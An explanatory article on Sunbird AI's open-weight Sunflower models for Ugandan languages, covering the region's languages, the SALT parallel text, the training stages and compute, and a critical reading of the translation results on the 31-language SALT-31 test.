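# Sunbird AI's Sunflower language models for Ugandan languages

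## Uganda's languages and the case for one model per region

Sunflower is a family of language models for Ugandan languages. Sunbird AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Kampala, released the first two, Sunflower 14B and Sunflower 32B, on 10 October 2025. They translate, answer questions and write in these languages, and anyone may download and run them. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper released with the models, reports more accurate translation in 24 of 31 languages than the leading commercial systems tested.

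A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. A model that does this well enough can also hold a conversation or translate. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what it has learned. The names 14B and 32B refer to models with roughly 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training a model of that size from scratch takes far more text than exists in any Ugandan language. Sunbird AI therefore adapted an existing general model, called a base model, and chose Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Sunflower models have open weights, meaning Sunbird AI has published their parameters and others can run the models on their own machines or train them further. A model can have open weights even if its makers don't publish the training text.

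### About forty languages, most of them short of text

Sources disagree on how many languages Uganda has. Nakayiza and Ssentanda (2015), in *Is English squeezing out local languages in Uganda?*, put the number at 41. Sunbird AI has used a figure of 43 languages and dialects, and Akera and colleagues write of "40 or so". The counts differ partly because it is hard to decide what is a language and what is a dialect. Runyankole and Rukiga, in the south-west, are so close that many linguists treat them as one language, and some count Aringa, in the north-west, as a dialect of Lugbara.

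Nearly all of Uganda's languages belong to one of three families, groups of languages with a common ancestor. Bantu languages such as Luganda and Lusoga are spoken in the south and centre of the country, Nilotic languages such as Acholi and Ateso in much of the north and east, and Central Sudanic languages such as Lugbara and Ma'di in the north-west. Two very small languages of the north-east, Ik and Soo, form a family of their own. A Luganda speaker can understand much of what a Lusoga speaker says because the two languages are closely related, but knowing Luganda doesn't give similar help with Lugbara, which belongs to a different family.

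English dominates schools, courts and government, according to the linguists Nakayiza and Ssentanda, while people from different ethnic groups often talk to each other in Luganda or Swahili. It is unclear how many Ugandans are comfortable in English. Nakayiza and Ssentanda knew of no recent census, so they used a 1972 figure from Peter Ladefoged, who found that 21% could hold a conversation in it. Sunbird AI's *Bridging the linguistic divide* (2023) illustrates the language barrier with the example of someone in a hospital or government office who cannot understand the signs and forms and does not know how to ask for help.

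Software could help here, but most Ugandan languages are low-resource, meaning there is little digital text or recorded speech to train a model on. People speak these languages far more than they write them, and much of the written material is in out-of-print books and school readers that nobody has put online.

Companies that build general models for the whole world choose languages by number of speakers, available data and likely revenue. Akera and colleagues call these "natural considerations", but point out that they result in patchy support for a few of the world's several thousand languages. ChatGPT officially supported 59 languages when they wrote, though it could manage more unofficially. A company that added languages in order of size would reach Luganda fairly early, but might never reach Kwamba, a small Bantu language on the Congolese border. According to *Language situation and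 endangerment in Uganda*, a talk in a Cambridge series on endangered languages, regional languages such as Luganda, Acholi and Ateso are already expanding at the expense of their smaller neighbours and endangering some of them.

Models can badly misinterpret languages they support only unofficially. Akera and colleagues asked ChatGPT, in Acholi, how to apply for a passport in Uganda. ChatGPT recognised the language but took *karatac*, part of the phrase for "passport", to mean "kilometres". It also took *atwero*, the verb at the start of the question, for a place name and asked which place the user meant. Sunflower 14B replied in Acholi with a list of steps. Sunflower's developers chose this example, so it does not show how common such errors are.

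### Sunbird AI and the SALT sentences

Sunbird AI registered as a nonprofit in 2019 to build practical AI systems for public benefit and publish them for others to reuse. It has close ties to Makerere University, Uganda's leading university. Its executive director, Ernest Mwebaze, co-founded the AI lab there and later worked at Google's research lab in Ghana and at the UN's Pulse Lab in Kampala. Another director, Engineer Bainomugisha (Engineer is his first name), chairs Makerere's computer science department. Sunbird has also mapped noise in Kampala and helped plan rural electricity supply.

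Sunbird AI took up language technology as a result of its work during the pandemic. In 2020 the team was analysing social media posts for the Ugandan health authorities to find out how people were reacting to Covid restrictions. Much of the most useful information was in local languages, for which there was little or no software.

Between October 2020 and January 2021, the team and the Makerere AI lab put together 10,000 English sentences and translated each into five languages. Sentences matched with their translations are called parallel text, and they are the basic material for teaching a program to translate. The English sentences drew on tweets, radio transcripts, newspapers and farmers' survey answers. Where privacy or copyright was a concern, the team wrote new sentences modelled on the originals.

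The collection grew into SALT, which has 25,000 sentences on subjects such as health, farming and society. Sunbird AI published each sentence in English, Luganda, Acholi, Ateso, Lugbara and Runyankole, so a developer can pair any two of these languages, such as Acholi and Lugbara, without going through English. Sunbird AI says it started from scratch because models trained on indiscriminately gathered web text can pick up its biases and abuse. Another reason was that some of these languages had no usable data before SALT.

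Akera, Mukiibi, Naggayi and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Translation For African Languages*, trained the first translation models on SALT. They reported average BLEU scores of 26.2 into English and 19.9 out of English. BLEU measures how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. The free website Sunbird Translate used such models, and Sunbird AI's *African Language Technology* describes it as translating between English and the five local languages. The site only translated, so users could not ask it how to treat a child's fever, as they can with Sunflower.

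The American Hewlett Foundation has supported the language project since it began in 2020 and also pays for Sunbird AI's general running costs. Hewlett Foundation's *Sunbird AI* (2021) records a three-year grant of $750,000, which the foundation later renewed. The developers thank Hewlett and IDRC Canada, a public body that funds research in developing countries, for supporting Sunflower.

For Sunflower, the team added professional translations of SALT into Rutooro, Runyoro and Swahili, bringing the total to eight languages besides English. The team tested the models in 31 languages but had no SALT text for 23 of them. Commissioning 25,000 translated sentences in each of those 23 would have been an enormous job, and for many of them the Bible was the only long text already translated. A model had to learn these languages largely by other means, and the case for a regional model is mostly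 about what those means could be.

### Why cover one country whole

Akera and colleagues propose choosing one region with many languages and including all of them in one model. The usual approach is to combine a few big languages from all over the world.

Their first reason is that what a model learns from one language carries over to related languages. Lugwere has little text, but its grammar is much like Luganda's. Both sort nouns into classes, make other words agree with them, and build long words out of many small parts. A model that has seen plenty of Luganda should therefore need fewer examples to learn Lugwere. The developers also expect some benefit between language families, from borrowed words and from shared places, customs and institutions. *SALT-31* (Nsumba, Akera and colleagues, 2026), a test set the same group published later, gives one English sentence about laying foundations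 in nine Ugandan languages. "Bricks" is *mataffaali* in Luganda, *matapwali* in Acholi, *amatapaalin* in Ateso and *mutufali* in Lugbara. This loanword has spread through all three families, and only the Lango translator used a different one.

Loanwords make languages less alike than shared grammar does, and Uganda's three language families share little grammar. The argument from related languages therefore supports building a model for each family, and families cross national borders. Text from Rwanda in Kinyarwanda, a Bantu language like Rukiga, may well improve a model's Rukiga more than text in Lugbara does. The published results do not settle the matter. Akera and colleagues compare their finished models with those of other developers, but they report no version of Sunflower trained on a single family or language, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from including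 neighbouring languages and how much from having more text.

Some indirect evidence that the languages interact inside the model comes from one of its errors. When volunteers wrote to Sunflower in Dhopadhola, for which it had very little training text, it sometimes answered in Acholi, a closely related language for which it had more.

The other two reasons concern the team more than the languages. People who live in a region can find material that a company abroad would never find. Sunbird AI scanned printed books and arranged to transcribe talk shows from Simba FM, a Kampala radio station. People who speak the languages also notice mistakes sooner, and understand them better, than a remote team that has to send everything to contractors. This advantage is presumably greater for Luganda than for Pokot, since a Kampala office has to seek out Pokot speakers just as a remote team would. Still,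 both reasons hold whether or not the languages are related, and they are the stronger part of the case.

Other groups had already built models for a region. Akera and colleagues discuss SEA-LION, from the government-backed programme AI Singapore, which covers 11 Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Burmese. Like Sunflower's developers, SEA-LION's developers trained existing base models further on regional text. But most of SEA-LION's languages are national languages with a large presence on the web, so a team can gather much of the text it needs online, which Sunflower's developers could not do. Akera and colleagues add that SEA-LION spans several nations and diverse language families, but this contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Uganda has three main language families.

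Akera and colleagues cite InkubaLM, a small model from 2024, as an example of a pan-African approach. It covers Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa, and they object that languages from such distant parts of the continent share few similarities that a model can exploit. The objection is fair for Yoruba and Hausa, but isiZulu and isiXhosa are very closely related. InkubaLM has only 0.4 billion parameters, a thirty-fifth as many as the smaller Sunflower model, so comparing the two cannot show much about the effect of the choice of languages.

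A model can also cover a single language rather than a region. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a model for Luganda alone, which its developers built from scratch, and credits SALT among the earlier work it builds on. Luganda has the most data of Uganda's indigenous languages, and a language with only a few thousand sentences could hardly support a model built this way. Sunbird AI has since widened its coverage, with a second version of Sunflower for 67 languages from across Africa.

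### What "31 languages" means

The number 31 comes from the test data, not the training data. To score its models on the same sentences in as many Ugandan languages as possible, Sunbird AI worked with language specialists at Makerere University to have 100 English sentences translated into 31 languages, all those for which the team could identify a professional translator. For several of these languages, according to Nsumba and colleagues, the translations were the first public parallel text other than the Bible.

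| Family | Languages in the test |
|---|---|
| Bantu (17) | Kinyarwanda, Kwamba, Lubwisi, Luganda, Lugungu, Lugwere, Lumasaba, Lunyole, Lusoga, Rukiga, Rukonjo, Runyankole, Runyoro, Ruruuli, Rutooro, Samia, Swahili |
| Nilotic (11) | Acholi, Alur, Ateso, Bari, Dhopadhola, Kakwa, Karamojong, Kumam, Kupsabiny, Lango, Pokot |
| Central Sudanic (3) | Aringa, Lugbara, Ma'di |

(Nsumba and colleagues give these totals in their main text, but their appendix has 9 Nilotic and 5 Central Sudanic languages, because it puts Bari and Kakwa in the second group. Linguists class both as Nilotic, and the average scores by family in the same paper fit the totals in the table.)

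Some of the languages on this list are not specific to Uganda. Swahili is spoken across East Africa, and Kinyarwanda is the national language of Rwanda. Most speakers of Bari live in South Sudan, and most speakers of Pokot live in Kenya. Nsumba and colleagues acknowledge that the set includes a few regional languages. Subtracting 31 from 40 therefore does not give the number of Ugandan languages that are missing. That number depends on how one counts, but the missing languages include Ik and Soo.

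Sources also give larger and smaller figures. Akera and colleagues write of extending coverage to "40+ languages" and, elsewhere, of "comprehension of nearly all Ugandan languages", but they don't list the 40+ languages or give translation scores for any outside the 31. The launch notice on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of Uganda's Ministry of ICT gives "more than five local languages", which is true but considerably understates the models' coverage. PC Tech Magazine's *Sunbird AI Launches a Multilingual AI Model to Bridge Language Gaps* gives "over 31".

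These counts don't measure quality. A language is among the 31 because a translator was available, and the models handle some of these languages much better than others. On chrF, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a translation matches a human one in short runs of letters, Sunflower 14B reached 0.71 from Swahili into English and 0.18 from Pokot into English.

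## Collecting the text and training the models

Collecting the text for Sunflower, much of it from paper and radio, took longer than the main training runs, which lasted about 8 hours for the 32B model and 6 hours for the 14B. Sunbird AI trained both models in three stages. Continued pretraining taught them the languages, supervised fine-tuning taught them to follow requests, and preference optimisation was meant to fix two remaining faults, false statements and endless repetition. By May 2026, the 14B had gone through a fourth stage, which used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

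### Web pages, Bibles, books and radio

The developers started with text that was already digital. They used MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in hundreds of languages, including some Ugandan ones, and Ugandan news articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added parallel text from several public collections, including FLORES-200, MT560 and Google's SMOL, and from their own SALT sentences. The web was only one of several sources, but the Ugandan technology site Techjaja was wrong to describe Sunflower's data as "not scraped from the web".

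The developers trained Sunflower on FLORES-200, which is best known as a test of translation, and on the Ugandan Cultural Context Benchmark, a set of questions and answers about Uganda. Developers usually keep tests out of the training text because a model that has seen the answers will score too well. Using them was reasonable because so little text was available, but a good score on either would now be weak evidence of Sunflower's ability.

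The Bible covered more languages than any other source. The team found translations in 28 languages that it could match verse by verse, so at least three of the 31 test languages had none. A complete Bible has roughly 4 million characters. If all 28 were complete, they would make up about a seventh of the final training text, and a much larger share in languages with little other text. Akera and colleagues warn that some of the translations use forms that people no longer speak. A model that has learned a language mostly from such a translation may well answer everyday questions in scriptural language.

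More modern or everyday language had to come from elsewhere. The team scanned out-of-print books, school textbooks and language guides, and extracted the text with optical character recognition. It also digitised dictionaries and collected proverbs and folklore from community archives. For spoken language, it transcribed over 500 hours of Simba FM talk shows, using a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper Large v3 that it had trained further on ten Ugandan languages. At about 900 characters a minute, 500 hours of talk comes to some 27 million characters, under 4% of the final text. Simba FM broadcasts from Kampala, so the recordings presumably added most to Luganda, where extra text was least needed.

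Scanning and transcription introduce errors. Page headers end up in the middle of sentences, and characters from PDF files can come out wrong. The developers removed what errors they could, while keeping the accents and special letters that some Ugandan languages need. They also removed duplicates and other text they judged superfluous, which cut the collection from around 1 billion characters to around 0.75 billion, or about 1,250 novels of 100,000 words each. They say the languages are unevenly represented but don't give the amount of text for each one, so outsiders can't check how closely a language's score follows that amount.

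### Machine-translated text for the scarcest languages

While building prototypes, the developers found that adding machine-translated text to the training text improved results in some of the languages with the least data. To make the translations, they further trained NLLB 3.3B, a Meta translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, on all their parallel text, then used it to translate English sentences into languages with little data. Sunbird AI had used a similar method for an earlier translator, whose training text included back-translated news articles.

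Akera and colleagues call this back-translation, but the term usually refers to translating in the other direction. To build a better translator from English into Kumam, for example, a developer would normally have a program translate genuine Kumam sentences into English. The model then learns to write from real Kumam, even though the English may be clumsy. Sunflower's developers translated from English instead, presumably because they had so little text in the Ugandan languages. A model can still learn to understand a language from clumsy sentences, especially if they are paired with clear English, but if it learns to write from them, it also learns the translator's mistakes.

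The paper does not give scores for the translator. Sunbird AI has published a translator of the same kind, *nllb-3.3b-salt-lr2e-4*, which may be the one it used here. From English, it scores 44 BLEU into Swahili and 29 into Luganda, but only 9 into Rutooro and 4 into Lusoga. BLEU tends to be lower for languages with long, many-part words, but Luganda has such words too, so this probably doesn't explain why Rutooro and Lusoga score so much lower than Luganda. Lusoga is one of Uganda's larger languages, and the translator was probably no better for the smaller ones, which most needed extra text.

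Later research gives the method a little support. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted several open models, including Qwen 3, to the 20 African languages with the most text. In a test on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, they added documents that GPT-4.1 had translated from English. The model's translation score rose from 62.3 to 63.2, and its maths score hardly changed. Adding noisy parallel text from the web improved the 4B model's translation a little but made a 12B model slightly worse. They suspect that larger models are more sensitive to poor data. If so, Sunflower's developers took a greater risk than Yu and colleagues did, because Sunflower's models are larger and its developers used a weaker translator.

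### Continued pretraining

Sunflower learns Ugandan languages mostly at this stage. It is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one), the same task Alibaba first used to train Qwen 3. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. Because the text includes parallel sentences, the model also starts learning to translate before it is given any instructions to do so.

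Alibaba publishes two versions of Qwen 3 at the 14B size. Qwen3-14B-Base only continues text, while Qwen3-14B has had further training to hold a conversation. Sources differ on which one Sunbird AI started from. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B Model Card*, the model's original description on the sharing site Hugging Face, names Qwen3-14B. The text of the updated card, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower 14B*, also names Qwen3-14B, but the site's family tree for the model lists Qwen3-14B-Base. The most likely explanation is in Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-FP4A16*, a page on a compressed version, which says that Sunflower was built from Qwen3-14B, which was itself built from Qwen3-14B-Base. The training text also suggests that Sunbird AI started from Qwen3-14B, because the developers included example conversations to keep the model from losing its "original instruction tuning", which only Qwen3-14B had.

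Language models often lose old skills when trained on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on web text alone, mostly in African languages, and it became much better at translation but slightly worse at maths and general knowledge. When they added computer code, maths texts and translated documents, its maths score rose from 23.8 to 30.9 and its knowledge score recovered. Akera and colleagues list no code or maths among their sources, so the conversations were their main stated protection against forgetting.

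The developers trained the models on a single pass through the text, in batches of 32,768 tokens (64 sequences of 512 tokens each). They packed short texts together to fill the sequences. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, rose to a peak of 0.0001 over the first 1% of training.

The paper doesn't give the number of adjustments, or steps, but it can be estimated from the amount of text and the batch size. English text has about four characters per token, but Qwen splits words from Ugandan languages into smaller pieces because its vocabulary contains few of them. If the average is three characters per token, 0.75 billion characters make 250 million tokens, or about 7,600 steps at 32,768 tokens per batch. The estimate would be about 9,200 steps at 2.5 characters per token and about 5,700 at four.

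Yu and colleagues used about 25 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as Sunflower's developers, but their batches held 4 million tokens each, so their runs had only about 6,300 steps. Sunflower's developers used small batches and so got a similar number of steps from far less text. This may partly explain why they found the results "highly sensitive" to batch size and learning rate. Sunflower's peak learning rate was also twice the one that worked best for Yu and colleagues, who wanted to balance learning new languages with keeping old knowledge.

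A sequence of 512 tokens holds roughly 1,500 characters, less than a page of a book, so during this stage the models were never trained on a longer passage in one piece. That length is enough for translating a sentence or a paragraph but is less suited to long documents. Yu and colleagues tried sequences of about 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and got their best results on reasoning tasks with 16,000.

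### How much computing it took

The developers trained every parameter in this stage, which takes far more memory than running the finished model. The training program typically stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, covering the number itself, the direction in which to adjust it and a record of recent adjustments. The 14B model therefore needs about 240 gigabytes, but the Nvidia H200 chips the developers used hold only 141 each, so they split the model across several chips with DeepSpeed ZeRO-3. They also tried FSDP, which divides the work in much the same way, but the model then made worse predictions on text they had kept out of the training data. In principle the two should give nearly the same result, so the cause was probably a difference in settings.

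According to Akera and colleagues, training the 32B model took around 8 hours on 8 chips, or 64 chip-hours, and training the 14B model took around 6 hours on 4 chips, or 24 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, the two runs together would cost about $350.

This covers only the final run of continued pretraining for each model. It leaves out the prototypes, the translation model, the radio transcription, the later training stages and the staff who scanned the books. Still, a university department or a small nonprofit could afford to repeat the final runs if it had the text.

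Sunbird AI's documentation page for the larger model, *Sunflower-32B*, gives a lower training time than the paper, about 6 hours on 4 chips, which is the same as for the 14B. This is hard to believe, since a model more than twice as large needs more than twice as much arithmetic for the same text. The paper's figure of 64 chip-hours is 2.7 times the 14B's 24, which is about what one would expect. Whoever wrote the page probably copied the line from the smaller model.

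### Supervised fine-tuning

A model that predicts Luganda text well may still not do what a user asks in Luganda, so supervised fine-tuning trains it on requests paired with good answers. Sunbird AI used 3,073 examples, of which 2,347 were translation and 726 were general, and trained on them once in batches of 16, for about 190 steps. But the original 14B model card and the 32B page both give "~700" pairs, and the card lists translation among them. That figure seems to count only the 726 general examples.

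Some of the translation examples contain deliberate errors like those a speech recogniser makes, so that the model can handle imperfect transcripts. Other examples ask for a summary, a corrected transcript, a poem or an explanation of a proverb. Three thousand examples are few for so many tasks and languages, but they could suffice because the model had already seen a lot of parallel text and only had to learn how to use it on request.

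For this stage the developers used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the existing parameters as they are and trains a small add-on, or adapter. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. To change a matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

B has r columns and A has r rows. Sunbird AI set both the rank, r, and the scaling factor, α, to 16, so the fraction α/r equals 1. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, ordinary training would adjust 26 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts about 164,000, or 0.6% as many. This saves memory and limits how far a few thousand examples can push the model away from what it learned in continued pretraining.

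The developers changed the training to fix two faults in their prototypes. The prototypes tended to repeat the user's request before answering it. They had been trained on the whole exchange, so they were learning to write requests as well as answers. In the final version, only the answer counted towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The prototypes also kept referring to an earlier question after the user had moved to a new one, so the developers joined unrelated requests into single conversations to teach the model to follow a change of subject.

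### Preference optimisation

After fine-tuning, the models translated well but were poor at conversation. They made false statements and sometimes got stuck repeating a word. Fine-tuning only shows a model what to write, so the developers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also shows it what to avoid. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected.

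One set of pairs dealt with facts. For a question about the title of the king of Buganda, the historic kingdom around Kampala, the preferred answer gives *Kabaka* and the rejected answer gives *Mwami*, a royal title from Rwanda and Burundi. In another pair, the preferred answer correctly names Melchior Ndadaye as Burundi's first Hutu president, and the rejected one gives an invented name, "Adrien Ruziki", and the wrong months for his election and death. The wrong answers are fluent and worded almost the same as the right ones, so the model has to learn from the difference in facts.

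The other set dealt with repetition, or "glitching". One example is a request for a cover letter in Rukonjo for a graphic design job. The preferred answer is a letter, while the rejected one, after two words, repeats *w'omubiiri* ("of the body") again and again.

The developers used a version of DPO from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which Pang and colleagues published in 2024. For a request x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is:

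L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ) − ( α / |y⁺| ) · log π(y⁺|x)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage began. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and |y⁺| is the length of the preferred answer in tokens. This α is unrelated to the α in LoRA.

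The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. It falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer becomes 55 times less likely and the rejected answer millions of times less likely. With β at 0.1, the first term still falls from 0.69 to about 0.22. The second term, the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, counteracts this because it rises whenever that answer becomes less likely. Sunbird AI set α to 1.0, which gives the two terms equal weight.

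Akera and colleagues report that the added term made training more stable and gave "subjectively better results" than standard DPO. They don't say how many pairs they used or count false statements and endless loops before and after. In their published examples of factual pairs, every preferred answer is a confident statement, and none is "I don't know." Pairs like these can correct particular facts, but they do little to train a model to hold back an answer when it lacks the information, and the finished models still gave made-up answers.

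### The 2026 update of the 14B

DPO needs someone to prepare both answers in advance, whereas in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the model writes several answers to each request during training. A program then gives each answer a score, called the reward. According to Red Hat's *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards with Training Hub* (2026), the developer provides a function that checks whether an answer is right, rather than the right answer itself. Training then makes answers that score above the average for their group more likely and the others less likely.

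Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The usual method subtracts the average, 0.5, from each reward and divides by the spread of the group, which gives +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The model becomes more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the last, and the two in the middle have no effect. An older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO doesn't need this second model, so it uses less memory, according to Tunix's *GRPO Demo*.

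Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B*, a documentation page last updated on 23 May 2026, lists GRPO as the model's fourth training stage, after preference optimisation. This stage was meant to improve factual accuracy, reasoning across languages and the consistency of answers. The page on the 32B model, from October 2025, lists only the first three stages.

Neither the documentation page nor the updated card describes the reward, although the results of GRPO depend almost entirely on it. For translation, the program could compare each answer with a human translation. For questions of fact, it would need a list of correct answers or another model as judge. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B*, which covers a later, smaller model, mentions "task-specific reward signals", and the 14B may have had something similar. There are signs that factual accuracy got special attention, as Featherless' *sunflower-14b-grpo-factuality_v11*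 (2026), a listing on a model-hosting site, shows a GRPO version of the 14B from March 2026 whose name suggests it was the eleventh attempt at improving it. A user called TReV-89 developed that version, and nothing in the listing connects it with the one Sunbird AI released.

The updated card compares the old and new versions in words. For example, factual question answering goes from "Moderate" to "Strong", and translation accuracy from "Strong" to "Improved". The only numbers on the card are translation scores, which are identical to those of October 2025: 0.419 chrF into English, 0.366 out of English, and 19.61 BLEU into English. A changed model would be unlikely to score the same to three decimal places in both directions. The new version may well be better, but the published scores almost certainly come from the model before GRPO.

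## Testing the models on 31 languages

Akera and colleagues judged Sunflower mainly by translation, because a program can score a model's translation by comparing it with a human's, and a model can't translate a language well without understanding much of it. They compared the two Sunflower models with four general chat models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3 and DeepSeek-Chat. All the scores are from October 2025, before the 14B model's GRPO update.

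### A hundred everyday sentences

The test set, SALT-31, consists of 20 short scenes, each five English sentences long. The scenes include a bank transaction, a visit to the doctor, shopping at a market, an emergency, advice to farmers and a speech by an official.

According to Nsumba and colleagues, the team asked several language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet, to write scenes that would make sense in Uganda, then picked one scene for each scenario. Native speakers translated the scenes, and a separate group of linguists and native speakers checked every translation for meaning, grammar and naturalness. This produced 3,100 translated sentences, or 6,200 test items, since each sentence can be used to test translation in both directions.

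The source texts for translation into English were translated from tidy English, so they contain little of the slang or language mixing found in real conversation. This probably makes the test easier than everyday use. The English sentences used to score the translations came from chat models, so the scoring may slightly favour rival models that write in a similar style.

### How chrF and BLEU work

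BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with the human one, called the reference, and lowers the score of a translation that is too short. chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, counts shared runs of letters, usually one to six letters long:

chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of letter runs in the translation that also occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths. Recall (R) is the share of letter runs in the reference that also occur in the translation, averaged the same way. β sets how much more recall counts than precision, and common software uses 2.

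Suppose the Luganda reference has *mataffaali* ("bricks") and a model writes *matafali*, the Lusoga form. The two words share runs as follows:

| Length of run | Shared runs | Runs in *matafali* | Runs in *mataffaali* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 letters | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 letters | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 letters | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 letters | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 letters | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Dividing the shared runs by the runs in each word and averaging gives P = 0.55 and R = 0.42, so chrF is 0.44. BLEU would give the word no credit. This difference matters in languages with long, many-part words, where one wrong prefix makes the whole word count as wrong.

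chrF rarely gets close to zero, because any two English texts share many short runs of letters. Qwen3-32B, the model that Sunbird AI adapted into the larger Sunflower, averaged 0.19 over both directions before that training, with a BLEU score under 3. A chrF of around 0.2 therefore suggests that a model understood very little.

### The average scores

Akera and colleagues report these averages over the 31 languages:

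| Model | chrF into English | chrF from English | BLEU into English | BLEU from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.435 | 0.357 | 20.6 | 7.6 |
| Sunflower 14B | 0.419 | 0.366 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 | 18.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Grok-3 | 0.347 | 0.247 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.308 | 0.237 | 11.3 | 5.9 |

The 32B model is better at translating into English, but the 14B model is slightly better at translating from English. More than doubling the model's size improved translation little, which suggests that the shortage of text limited performance more than the number of parameters did.

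Gemini's average BLEU score for translation from English is nearly tied with the 14B's and slightly higher than the 32B's, although both Sunflower models clearly lead it on chrF. Perhaps Sunflower gets more parts of words right without getting many more whole words right. Or a few languages in which Gemini is strong, such as Swahili, may raise its average BLEU. The paper doesn't give BLEU scores for translation from English into each language, which would show which explanation is right.

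The developers also tested open models. Sunbird AI's training raised Qwen3-32B's chrF score from 0.19 to 0.40, which is the clearest evidence that the training worked. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.23, but its outputs contained more than three word errors for every word in the reference, which is only possible if they were much longer than the reference. The model probably added explanations or kept generating text after the translation. This extra text, rather than weak ability in the languages, may explain part of its low score.

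### Where "24 of 31" comes from

When the scores for each language are averaged over both translation directions, the 14B model beats all four chat models in 24 languages and the 32B does so in 25. The difference is Ruruuli, where the 14B is 0.003 behind Gemini. The developers' own counts are inconsistent. A caption in their paper gives 24 as the 32B's count, while the main text gives it as the 14B's, and Sunbird AI notes that the 32B's model card has both 24 and 25.

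Both models lose in the same six other languages. Three of these, Swahili, Luganda and Kinyarwanda, have the most text online, so general models already know them well. In the other three, Kupsabiny, Pokot and Kwamba, every model is poor. The table shows some of the wins and losses, with both directions averaged:

| Language | Sunflower 32B | Sunflower 14B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugbara | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.22 (Gemini) |
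| Ateso | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 (Gemini) |
| Acholi | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45 (Gemini) |
| Runyoro | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 (Gemini) |
| Luganda | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 (Gemini) |
| Swahili | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 (GPT-4o) |
| Kwamba | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 (Gemini) |
| Pokot | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 (Gemini) |

Sunflower 32B scored 19.4 BLEU translating Lugbara into English, which is good enough to be useful. The best rival, Grok-3, scored 6.7, which is close to useless. Gemini translated Luganda slightly better than Sunflower did. It also narrowly won in Pokot, but that lead has no practical value because all six models scored between 0.18 and 0.21 into English.

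Averaging the two directions also hides a large difference between them. Each Sunflower model leads in 27 languages when translating from English, but into English the 32B leads in 19 and the 14B in only 14, with a tie in Lunyole. Akera and colleagues claim "state of the art comprehension" in most Ugandan languages, but translation into English tests comprehension better than translation from English, and the 14B leads in fewer than half of the languages in that direction.

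The 32B model's advantage over Gemini in translating into English comes entirely from languages outside the Bantu family. It averages 0.369 to Gemini's 0.307 on the 14 Nilotic and Central Sudanic languages, and 0.489 to Gemini's 0.491 on the 17 Bantu languages.

### Did covering a whole region help?

Nsumba and colleagues think the results support training a model on a region's languages together. In translation from English, the 14B Sunflower model's average chrF falls from 0.41 on Bantu languages to 0.31 on Nilotic and 0.30 on Central Sudanic languages, while GPT-4o's falls from 0.32 to 0.14 and 0.09. The researchers attribute Sunflower's smaller drop to transfer between related languages.

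The scores could also be explained by Sunbird AI having text that the other companies lacked. Sunflower's two largest leads are in Lugbara and Ateso, and it had SALT sentences for both. It had none for Aringa, a very close relative of Lugbara. If knowledge carried over easily between related languages, Aringa should have benefited a great deal, yet the 14B model scores 0.26 from Aringa into English and 0.45 from Lugbara. Lango suggests that knowledge can carry over. It also had no SALT text, but it is close to Acholi, which did, and the 14B scores 0.51 from Lango and 0.53 from Acholi. However, Gemini does nearly as well in both, so even this result may owe little to Sunbird AI's choice of languages.

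The developers could distinguish between the two explanations by training one 14B model on the full collection and another on Bantu text alone, then comparing them on the Bantu languages. If the text from the other families helped, the first model would do better. The developers have not reported such an experiment. They could also remove the Acholi text and measure how much performance on Lango fell. Each version would need only about 24 chip-hours of continued pretraining.

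### A translation program and a general knowledge test

Besides chat models, the developers compared Sunflower with Meta's translation model NLLB on Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. Sunflower scores higher than NLLB when translating all three into English. Its lead in Luganda is probably larger than the comparison shows, because the developers seem to have copied in Sunflower's scores for translating English into Luganda. The comparison lists 0.567 for the 32B model and 0.563 for the 14B, while their main results list 0.596 and 0.616.

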